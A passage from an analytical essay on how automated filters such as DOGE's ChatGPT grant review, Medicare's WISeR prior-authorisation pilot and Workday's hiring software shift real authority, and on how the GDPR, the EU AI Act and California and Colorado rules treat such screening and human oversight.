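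McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, she ordered the government to rescind the letters but did not require it to pay the grants at once. The ruling came too late for some people to recover what they had lost. Lee Jasperse, one of the plaintiffs, had turned down other major assignments for a fellowship that depended on NEH money, and lost the fellowship when the money stopped.

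ChatGPT does not seem to have chosen which grants to cancel. DOGE cancelled about 97 per cent of the grants on its two lists, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". His email implies that the lists included grants whose own rationale gave no reason to cancel them. If DOGE cancelled grants even when ChatGPT answered "no", a better prompt would have changed the stated reasons more than the outcome. Dahl's M would then be close to zero for ChatGPT's answer and close to 1 for DOGE's decision to clear out the previous administration's grants. Anyone with the spreadsheets could test this by comparing how often DOGE cancelled the "yes" grants and the "no" grants.

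McDonald knew which grants were at stake and asked for some of them back, so DOGE did not defeat him by controlling his agenda. He lost because other people could send letters in his name. The software mattered because it let two people who knew nothing about the humanities produce written reasons for a very large number of cancellations within three weeks.

### Medicare's reviews

In the Medicare case, the software is a regular part of the procedure. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began to require approval for 13 services in six states, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The pilot programme, WISeR, covers treatments that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as epidural injections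 for back pain. A doctor can skip the request, but then faces a review after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that the coverage rules have not changed, and that any recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician. So CMS has formal authority and sets the written criteria. The company builds the software that compares a patient's file with them, and critics complain that doctors cannot see how the comparison is made.

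The companies also have a financial interest in these decisions. CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims and says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds, cost Medicare an average of $21,200 per service in 2024. If a company's share were 10 per cent (an invented figure), preventing one treatment at that average price would earn it $2,120. The penalty for inappropriate decisions offsets this only if somebody discovers that the patient needed the treatment. A company can also keep its appeal rate low by making appeals difficult rather than by making good decisions.

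Cohere Health, the company that handles Texas under the programme, claims that its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in a newsletter that opposes the programme, contrasts this claim with an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt.

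Both statements can be true. Suppose the software approves 50 of every 100 requests immediately and sends the rest to clinicians. If the company makes the software stricter, so that it approves only 30, another 20 requests go to the clinicians. The software still hasn't denied anything, and the clinicians may approve all 20, but those patients now have to wait. The newsletter cites an executive at a group of urologists in Ohio who estimated that requests took two weeks, against a target of 72 hours.

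In this example the clinicians approve 12 of the 50 requests that the software left to them, or 24 per cent. As with the Supreme Court's clerks, a rate close to zero would not by itself show that anyone was deferring to the software. To test for that, an auditor would have to give clinicians some of the same files without the software's assessment. Knowing how long they spend on each file would also help. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians will often defer to the AI, and the experiments on automated advice partly support this concern.

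The best evidence on the programme's effects comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) gives the results for the first six months. Relative to the other states, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other covered services by 19.5 per cent. Services that did not need approval showed no significant change, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely explanation.

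Neprash stressed that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of AI, because before the programme these states mostly required no prior approval. Human reviewers with paper forms might have reduced treatment just as much.

Some of the missing treatments probably never reached a reviewer. CBS News interviewed Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for an injection in his spine. After the programme began, he had to make an extra trip, and then his clinic asked him to come again to fill in a form about how he felt, which he hasn't done. If he stays at home, the decline in treatment will include his injection, even though no software or clinician refused it. His case is much like that of the young charities that don't apply because they have read the rule on audited accounts.

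Appeals also miss patients like Curry, and they are a poor measure of accuracy even for patients whom a reviewer did refuse. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* mentions a lawsuit over a private insurer's tool in which the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90 per cent of denials were overturned on appeal. Even if that is right, the rate may not hold for denials that were never appealed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win 9 times, the success rate is 90 per cent, but we still don't know how many of the other 990 denials were wrong.

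CMS has shown that it can discipline the companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and received about 1,800 pages. TechTarget reports that within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, to submit such a plan because it had missed its deadlines. These interventions concerned delays, technical failures and poor communication, which CMS can see from outside. Checking whether a denial was correct requires reading the patient's file, which CMS hired the companies to do.

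### Workday's hiring software

The Workday dispute is about whether an employer with full control of its hiring actually exercises it. Employers use the company's platform to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used it had rejected him more than 100 times. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the platform's tools scored, ranked and in some cases automatically rejected applicants, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They say that older, disabled and minority applicants suffered disproportionately.

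In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the claims against Workday to continue, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She considered whether the allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit, and has not decided whether they are true. Workday, quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" of the process.

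An employer could have full control in this sense and still never open an application below some score. The grants official likewise has full control over her 40 files. The important questions are who chose the score and how many of the applications below it a recruiter looked at before the rejections went out. The company's records might answer both if the case gets far enough for them to be disclosed.

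Mobley became suspicious when a rejection arrived at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that other rejections came within minutes of his applying. A very fast rejection is good evidence that nobody read the application. A rejection at 1:30 is weaker evidence, because a system can send out overnight what a recruiter decided in the afternoon. Neither shows who wrote the rule. The employer may have told the system to reject anyone who answered no to a question about a licence, in which case the employer is the configurer and Workday supplied the form.

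The number of rejections is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. If each application has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an interview, someone who sends 100 will get no interviews 13 per cent of the time. If the chance is 5 per cent, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. To show discrimination, the plaintiffs need to compare people like Mobley with similarly qualified applicants who are younger, white or not disabled.

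Their more specific allegation is that the software counts "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, against applicants, which could disadvantage people who have been ill. This would matter much more in software than in one recruiter's habits. Suppose 30 per cent of recruiters reject anyone with a year's gap. If an applicant with such a gap applies to ten employers, each with its own recruiter, the chance that all ten reject her for it is about 6 in a million. If the ten employers share a program with the rule built in, all ten will reject her.

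A vendor can therefore have an influence over applicants that no single employer has, even if it doesn't intend to use it. How much influence it has depends on which settings customers can change and how many customers keep the defaults. If Workday is right that customers control the criteria, ten employers may apply ten different rules, and an applicant then has a much better chance of passing at least one than if all ten used the same rule.

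Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says that the stated reason for some of her rejections was that she lacked a minimum requirement that she in fact met. Either software or a tired recruiter could easily make such a mistake. A rejected applicant can't tell which one made it, and an employer that never looks at rejected applications won't learn of it.

### Whether power moves to the configurer or the system

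Shariff's claim that power moves to whoever controls an AI system's objective and permissions only partly fits these cases. Fox wrote the prompt and chose which grants to run through it, so he was the configurer. But if an NEH archivist had typed the same prompt and received the same answers, nothing would have happened to the grants. Fox's power came from his position at DOGE and his ability to get letters sent. The Medicare companies fit the claim better, because their contracts give them a role in the procedure and how their software handles a request affects a patient.

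Shariff does allow for some of this. He argues that authority exists in several forms at once, including a person's actual standing, the written procedure and the permissions a computer enforces, and that these easily diverge. He proposes a score for the gap between the authority an organisation documents and the authority people exercise. Auditors would estimate it from decision logs, the network of who influences whom, and structured questioning of staff. At the NEH the gap was about as wide as it can get, since the law and the letters named McDonald as the decision-maker while the emails showed that Fox and Cavanaugh made the decisions.

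He also thinks AI agents make such gaps more dangerous by removing the human judgment that used to compensate for them. That may well happen when software carries out decisions on its own, but it did not happen here. McDonald used his judgment and put it in writing, but two other people prevailed.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, make the rival claim that certain advanced AI systems have become centres of power themselves. They base this on how the systems function, and do not suggest that they are conscious or are persons. They argue that we treat states and companies as actors because of their position in society and their effects, and that some AI systems now screen job applicants, decide on loans and organise information with very little human involvement. They add that nobody can fully predict the results or attribute them entirely to one person.

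ChatGPT's answer about the plastics industry fits that last description. Fox did not predict it, and nobody wrote a rule that linked building codes to DEI. But unpredictability alone does not make something a centre of power. Nobody would call a hat powerful because the grants official drew 40 applications from it, even though nobody could predict or choose the result.

Unlike drawing names from a hat, a trained model can make errors that lean consistently in one direction. If it treats nearly every mention of a minority as a sign of DEI, it has the same effect as a policy, even though nobody wrote one. Somebody may still be able to change that policy. Fox could have added a definition of DEI in a minute, and he and Cavanaugh could have ignored the answers. CMS would find it harder to replace a contractor in the middle of a pilot, and an employer might find it harder still to do without its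 hiring platform. In those cases the deploying office has lost some control, mostly to a company that had power over its customers long before it used AI.

These cases therefore favour a modified version of Shariff's view, in which whoever configures a filter has power to the extent that somebody able to act relies on its output. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors make their claim only about some advanced systems, so a one-question prompt does not refute it. A better test would be a system whose criteria nobody chose and nobody could change without giving up something they depended on.

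The government made a version of the rival claim in court, arguing that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports. Her answer concerns responsibility, and a court can hold an office responsible for software that it barely influenced. Still, the exchange shows a practical danger in calling a program a centre of power, because the people who chose the program can then blame it.

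In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed 209 publications and other records, mostly on journalism and AI. They describe editorial judgment in newsrooms moving inward to language models, through habit and the design of the work rather than explicit policy, and outward to the vendors and platforms that newsrooms depend on. Their review is interpretive, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might have organised the material differently. It is better evidence of how researchers understand this shift than of how often it changes editors' decisions.

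Their definition of editorial authority helps explain why the two claims seem to conflict. It separates the right to decide, whose knowledge people accept as legitimate, and who is accountable for the result. An editor who lets a model choose the day's stories may keep the right to decide and remain accountable, while her staff consider the model's choices better informed than hers. Researchers who study how she works will see authority moving to the model, while those who look at who can alter the model will see it moving to the vendor.

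### When a filter strengthens the person in charge

Software can also increase a formal decision-maker's real authority. Medicare has long had rules about which treatments it will cover, but it mostly paid without checking in advance. CBS News cites a warning from the health department's inspector general that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates more when investigating takes less effort. If software makes it affordable to check requests before treatment, Medicare can use a right it had largely left to doctors. The fall in treatments suggests that some control moved away from doctors. Whether it moved to Medicare or to the companies depends on how far CMS checks the companies' work.

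A program can also search for what human staff left out. The grants official could use one to search the 960 rejected applications for the ten that most resemble her best past awards. She would then depend less on her staff. Similarly, the directors in Pettigrew's study would have depended less on Jim Kenny if they could have compared the computers on offer another way.

Fox did something similar when he used ChatGPT to recheck the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". This made him much less dependent on the staff, whose judgment he evidently did not trust. But it was nearly worthless as a check on their work because he never read the applications behind ChatGPT's answers. A second filter can help a decision-maker choose which files to open, but if she opens none, she is only relying on a different filter's conclusions.

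Uniform software also makes some mistakes easier to find and correct. Suppose a badly written rule wrongly rejects 30 of the 960 applications. An auditor who reads 100 of the 960 at random has a better than 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 30. If the log records which rule rejected each application, the auditor can then find all the others, and the agency can fix the rule once. If instead ten human readers make three mistakes each, and each reader has a different reason, the auditor is just as likely to find one mistake but can use it to find only the other two by the same reader.

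Because a program applies the same rule to every applicant, no one with a characteristic it screens out gets through by luck. That is a good reason to audit a program soon after it starts, before it has treated several years of applicants the same way.

A log can be useful for checking a filter's reasons. The NEH spreadsheet preserved the prompt and the answer for each grant, so McMahon could compare ChatGPT's reasons with the descriptions line by line. A person skimming 1,162 descriptions might have left only a column of ticks.

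That spreadsheet came out only because of a lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record. McDonald, whose name was on the letters, learned about ChatGPT too late to ask how it had reached its answers. A log gives the formal decision-maker an advantage only if she knows it exists and can read it before deciding.

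She also needs to know whether the log records the actual cause of a decision. When a program rejects an application for lack of audited accounts, the log can record that cause. ChatGPT's explanations are less informative. Fox prompted it to begin with yes or no, and a language model writes its answer in order, so unless it had worked through the question beforehand, the explanation came after the verdict and could not have influenced it.

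To find the cause, an auditor would have to change a project's description and run it again, for example by removing the word "Jewish" from the description of the project on the writings attributed to Moses. She would have to run each version several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. She would also need the version of ChatGPT that Fox used, which only the vendor can provide.

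## Legal tests and safeguards for automated filtering

McMahon could hold the government responsible for cancelling the humanities grants without measuring how much ChatGPT had influenced the decision. But laws on automated decisions attach duties to decisions that a machine makes, or largely makes, so legislators and judges have to settle where preparing a decision ends and making one begins. Two European Union laws draw this line in different places.

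### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that runs a filter can argue that this right does not apply because somebody else makes the decision later.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and supplies the score to lenders. Its scoring reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman's loan application after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score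 and described its method in broad terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

That was true as a matter of formal authority. The lender could have ignored the score and lent her the money, and SCHUFA had no power to grant or refuse a loan.

The CJEU nevertheless held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. No person had calculated the score, so it was solely automated. It also affected people significantly, because the referring German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Whether a bank employee had read the woman's application and signed the refusal made no difference, because the court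 treated the score itself as the decision.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't have that information. The bank would have formal authority to refuse but could not give the reasons for most of its refusals.

Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the result.

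Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use the score. Like the 98 per cent for the Supreme Court's clerks, that description is an agreement rate, so it doesn't measure how many decisions the score changed. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 80 of them after reading the same applications without a score, Dahl's M for the score is only 0.15. The CJEU's test would treat this score the same as one that changed 60 decisions to refusals.

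This is probably the right choice for a court, because a regulator can get refusal rates from a bank's records, but nobody can rerun last year's lending without the scores. But the test has an odd consequence for the scoring agency. The same calculation may be a decision about applicants at a bank that follows the score almost automatically, but not about applicants at a bank that treats it as one fact among many.

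The bank may also have more control than the ruling suggests. SCHUFA determines how applicants rank, but if the bank chooses its own cut-off, it decides how many pass. It can lower the cut-off and refuse fewer people with the same scores. The ruling does not prevent both from being responsible for decisions.

### What a rejected person can find out

The GDPR protects people, not organisations, so a charity rejected by the grants software has no rights under Article 22. Suppose the grants agency is in the EU and also runs an emergency fund for people who can't pay their rent. Again 1,000 apply, the software forwards 40, and the official can help 20.

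The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling in case C-203/22, on explaining automated decisions to rejected applicants. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her credit standing as insufficient. The firm doubted that she could pay even €10 a month. Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The firm also told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

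The CJEU held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, briefly and in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough.

This kind of explanation is similar to the test for a filter, except that it changes the applicant's data instead of the filter's criteria. In the emergency fund, the agency could tell a woman that she scored 61, that the fortieth applicant scored 64, and that a second child would have raised her score to 66. She could then check whether the agency had counted her children correctly. But because the software takes the top 40, the cut-off depends on who else applies. It might be 70 next year, so she couldn't rely on the explanation to decide whether to apply again.

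She also has to trust that the explanation is true, and the applicant in the Dun & Bradstreet case had good reason not to. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to hand over the formula and a list of other scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure. If a company claims that the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

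The applicant has a right to an explanation, but the GDPR gives the official no equivalent right. A rejected tenant with a good lawyer could therefore know more about the filter than the official named on the refusal.

### Preparatory tasks in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI systems before anyone uses them. An annex lists uses that can make a system "high-risk", in eight areas including hiring, education and essential public benefits. Companies may sell a high-risk system only if it meets requirements including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

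Those requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Latvia's central bank says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products.

The Act has its own line between preparing a decision and making it. In the amended text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

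- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption for "preparatory" tasks never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, economic situation or reliability. A program that scores people by merit or need almost always does this, so it would rarely qualify, even if it only produces a shortlist. SCHUFA's scores would not qualify either.

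The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close two more loopholes. A provider could not make a system low-risk just by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting a filter into several harmless-looking programs would not work either, because the Commission would judge them together if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the draft calls for a narrow reading of all the exemptions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation.

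The European Commission has also published draft examples from hiring. A tool that produces a list of the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their choice. A tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register is exempt because it reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up on any problem.

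The action taken after a check matters more than the check itself. Suppose the emergency fund's software looks for a copy of each applicant's lease. If it alerts a clerk when the lease is missing, and the clerk phones the applicant, it is much like the bar membership tool. If it removes every application that lacks one, the check is just as simple, but the official will never see those applications.

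Another of the Commission's examples is less convincing. The draft says that a program that reads CVs and organises them in a database for recruiters to search has no material effect on who gets selected. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory ones.) Suppose the program fails to recognise a required licence on 20 of 1,000 CVs. When a recruiter searches for people with the licence, those 20 candidates don't appear, so they are excluded from selection even though nobody has ranked or rejected them.

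Vendors make the first judgment about whether an exemption applies. They can "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk, in the words of the law firm Freshfields, but must document their reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. The Council of the EU (2026) kept the registration duty in the Omnibus but reduced the information required in each entry to save companies money. A regulator can still ask for the full assessment if it has noticed the entry and has reason to doubt it.

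The AI Act also classifies a system by the purpose its provider describes in instructions, contracts and advertising, whereas the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling looked at what banks did with a score. A vendor can therefore know its duties before it has any customers. The European Commission's draft guidelines address customers who use a general chatbot for a purpose its provider didn't describe. They would treat a chatbot marketed for almost everything as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. A customer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties itself. An official who asked a chatbot which tenants deserved help could therefore make her agency a provider of high-risk AI with a single prompt.

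### California, Colorado and the grant office

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A signature alone is not enough. An official who approves the software's 20 names without opening a file does not meet the test, despite having the authority to change the decision, because they have not done the review.

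Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, had a much wider test than California's. It covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person, meaning that its output assisted the decision and could alter the result. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 while members argued over changes, so the 2024 wording may not reflect current duties.

None of these laws does much for the charities in the original grant programme. Like the GDPR, the two American laws protect individuals. The relevant entries in the AI Act's annex refer to "natural persons", and under the European Commission's draft, a system intended only to assess companies or other legal persons falls outside such entries. The draft is less clear about people who apply in their own name for a small business. It counts sole traders as natural persons, but in one of its examples, scoring the owner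 of an unincorporated business using only business data does not count as evaluating a natural person.

The emergency fund is a better test case. California's rules would not apply to it because they bind businesses, not public agencies. The table compares how the four tests would treat the fund if each law covered it.

| Test | The 960 people whom software rejects | The 40 people whose files the official reads, with scores attached |
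|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions | Automated decisions only if she draws strongly on the scores |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system | Same high-risk system, however carefully she reads |
| California | Covered, if each rejection is a separate decision | Not covered if she understands the scores, reviews the files and can change the result |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Covered | Covered if the scores help her decide and could alter the result |

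The tests differ most when the official reads carefully. Under the AI Act and Colorado's original wording, the system stays regulated even then. Under California's rules, her careful reading can take the system out of regulation, and under Article 22 it probably does so for the 40.

The California entry for the 960 depends on what counts as one decision. If the decision is "which 20 of these 1,000 people get help", a qualified human made it after reviewing a good deal of information. If each refusal is a decision, no human took part in 960 of them. The second reading fits the facts better, because each of those 960 tenants cares about her own application, and nobody looked at it. But a lawyer for the agency would argue for the first reading.

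The SCHUFA ruling also leaves some doubt about the 40. The CJEU was concerned about a score that passes from one company to another, where the applicant can't get an explanation from either. If the agency calculates the scores itself, it can explain them, so that part of the court's reasoning applies less strongly. An agency that buys its scores from a vendor is in a position much closer to the German bank's.

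### Human oversight and Green's objection

The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override or disregard its output, and stop the system. The article also requires two people to verify a result before anyone acts on it, but only for some biometric identification systems.

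Most of this suits a system that gives advice. If the software recommends a tenant, the official can override the recommendation. The 960 rejections are also output, and on a sensible reading of Article 14 she should be able to see and reverse them. But the article doesn't say so explicitly, and its duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A vendor could provide a stop button, a training session on automation bias and a clear explanation of the 40 scores, and claim to have complied.

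Providers must also keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Because the official runs the fund only once a year, a vendor that kept logs for the minimum period could delete this year's rejections before she noticed anything strange about next year's.

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green made a more basic objection. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms on the assurance that a human will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line official rather than on whoever chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence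 that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

His first claim is too general. Alerts about biased search results and colour-coded uncertainty in a chatbot's answers both helped people resist errors. In the wildfire game, people and software together did slightly better than the software alone. These results suggest that oversight can work when it is designed and tested for a particular task, which is close to what Green asks agencies to prove.

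A later experiment also gives Green's pessimism some support. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, biased recommendations swayed even some people who thought poorly of them, although those people could see the candidates they were choosing among. An overseer who sees only a shortlist is in a worse position, so Green's pessimism is more justified for filters than for advice.

His second claim, about legitimacy, is harder to test. A researcher would have to compare agencies that could promise human review with similar agencies that could not, and see which bought worse systems. The experiments on deference cannot test this claim because nobody in them was deciding whether to adopt an algorithm.

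The structure of a law shows whether it rewards a token reviewer. Under Article 22, an agency that adds a human may escape the prohibition, which is the incentive Green describes. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this incentive because adding a human who nearly always follows the score does not avoid the prohibition. California's rules weaken it by defining what the human has to do. The incentive is smallest under the AI Act, because human review is itself a duty and does not remove any of the others. That answers part of Green's objection, though an agency could still point to its reviewer when the public complains. How well Article 14 works in practice will remain unknown until at least December 2027, when the first systems have to comply.

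### Safeguards for cases nobody sees

A safeguard has to match the way a filter takes control. Warning the official about automation bias can't restore a file the software has removed, so somebody has to review the files it excluded.

The simplest way to check the filter is to read a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the official reads 60 of the 960 and finds 3 people who should have been on the shortlist. Her best estimate is 48 such people among the 960, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 130. This is enough to show that the filter has a problem, but the range is too wide to show whether a small change in the criteria has fixed it.

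She may also read the sample differently because she knows the software rejected these people. The agency could instead add five random rejections to her shortlist each year without marking them, so that she reads 45 files. If she funds 2 of the 20 people added over four years, some of the people the software removes can compete with those it keeps. This method would also show what the official would have done, which is the half of the counterfactual test that rerunning the software leaves out. The case for both methods is statistical. The hiring and search experiments did not test whether officials who see such samples change their filters, and an agency could easily collect the results and do nothing.

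A right to call up unseen cases works differently, because it may mainly influence whoever draws up the list. In the shortlist example with five projects, the official got a better project without making any requests. The field evidence is encouraging but indirect. Supreme Court justices can call up any petition, and they took more cases than their clerks recommended. House members who used discharge petitions passed bills that the leadership had kept off the floor. In both settings people knew roughly what they were missing, whereas an official with the same right but only a list of 960 reference numbers has much less idea which cases to call up.

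Article 22 can give the applicants a similar right, since they may ask for a human to review their case. They know which case to pull out and have a strong reason to do so. But confident or well-advised people are more likely to ask. Reviews also add work. If only 5 per cent of the 960 ask, the official has 48 more files, which more than doubles her reading.

A second filter takes less of her time. If two programs each choose 40 people and agree on 30, she has 50 files to read instead of 40, and the 20 on which the programs disagree are a sensible place to start. As in Donahue and colleagues' model, this helps only if the two programs make different mistakes. An agency would have to check that, and could do so by sampling from the people both programs rejected, so the second filter doesn't remove the need for a sample.

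### Published rules, reading time and defaults

Publishing the criteria and the cut-off lets outsiders criticise the configurer's choices, though it does not bring back any filtered-out file. A tenants' group might notice that the software counts a missed rent payment against people who are applying because they can't pay their rent. But applicants can also learn from the criteria what to fake, and as the charities in the accounts example showed, publication can reduce the number of recorded rejections without changing who gets money.

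Published rules can also be wrong, as Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to its customer seems to have been. An agency that publishes its criteria should therefore also let an auditor run test applications through the software and compare the results with the published rules. Testing a simple cut-off would take an afternoon. If the software uses a model trained on past awards, it may be impossible to state the rule accurately and briefly enough to be worth publishing.

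Giving the reviewer more time addresses workload, which in Aghion and Tirole's model shifts real authority to whoever does the investigating. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time per file. If the official needs half an hour for each application, her 40 files take 20 hours, a sample of 60 takes another 30, and all 1,000 would take more than 12 working weeks. An agency could have time to review the sample but probably not all 1,000, and it can make this calculation before it promises "meaningful" review.

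The evidence that more time helps is weak. The Supreme Court's September meeting is crowded, but the clerks are also inexperienced then, so the two effects are hard to separate. More time would not have helped the acting chair of the humanities endowment, because he lacked the power to make his objections binding.

The evidence for changing a default is stronger than the evidence for most of these safeguards. Oregon's safety net weakened its school boards' threats, and alternating the search results removed a bias that warnings only reduced. For the emergency fund, an equivalent change would be to let unspent money carry over, so that the official can refuse a bad list. Another would be to show her the 40 files in random order, without scores, until she has formed her own view, though neither change would bring back any of the 960 people filtered out.

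To protect those people, the agency could make "undecided" the default instead of "rejected", so that no application fails until a person confirms it. Medicare's programme has a similar rule, under which a clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. This default guarantees that a person is involved, but that person may have 960 confirmations to get through and a strong incentive to rush. The agency would also need to limit how many refusals one person may confirm in a day, and accept that some applicants will wait longer.

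The laws also set different defaults. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so it protects a tenant who doesn't know that software read her application. California gives people a right to opt out of some automated decisions, with exceptions. That protects only those who notice the option and use it, and a person about to lose her home is unlikely to read the privacy notice first.

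## Whether the formal decision-maker can take control back

All these safeguards assume that the official keeps the filter, but she could also get rid of it. She can change the criteria, hire another vendor or give the files back to human readers, and nobody in the agency can overrule her. The main objection to the saying "power changes interface" is therefore that the filter has power only as long as she allows it. The objection describes her legal position correctly, but she will use her rights only if that makes her better off than leaving the filter alone.

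### The cost of stepping in

Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start a project without asking, and the principal can stop it afterwards, at a cost. They compare this to a president whom a legislature can remove by impeachment, and to managers who may lose control of a company in a takeover.

Suppose the principal's favourite project is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8 to her. Half the time the agent picks the same project, and otherwise his choice is worth nothing to her. Switching to her favourite after he has started costs her 5. When they disagree, she therefore lets his choice stand if her favourite is worth 3, but switches if it is worth 8, which leaves her with 3. The table shows her average payoff if both always know what the projects are worth.

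| Arrangement | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|
| The agent needs her approval before he starts | 5.50 |
| She can reverse his choice at a cost of 5 | 3.50 |
| She cannot reverse his choice | 2.75 |

The formal decision-maker recovers only about a quarter of what she lost by giving up prior approval if she has the right to step in afterwards. This comparison doesn't include the extra effort the agent makes when she overrules him less often.

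If stepping in costs the decision-maker 5, an agent who knows this can take almost 5 from her on every project without prompting her to intervene. The school board in the budget model exploited its voters in the same way, because they would get a bad outcome if they rejected its proposal. Members of the US House face a similar deterrent when they consider signing a discharge petition against their own leaders.

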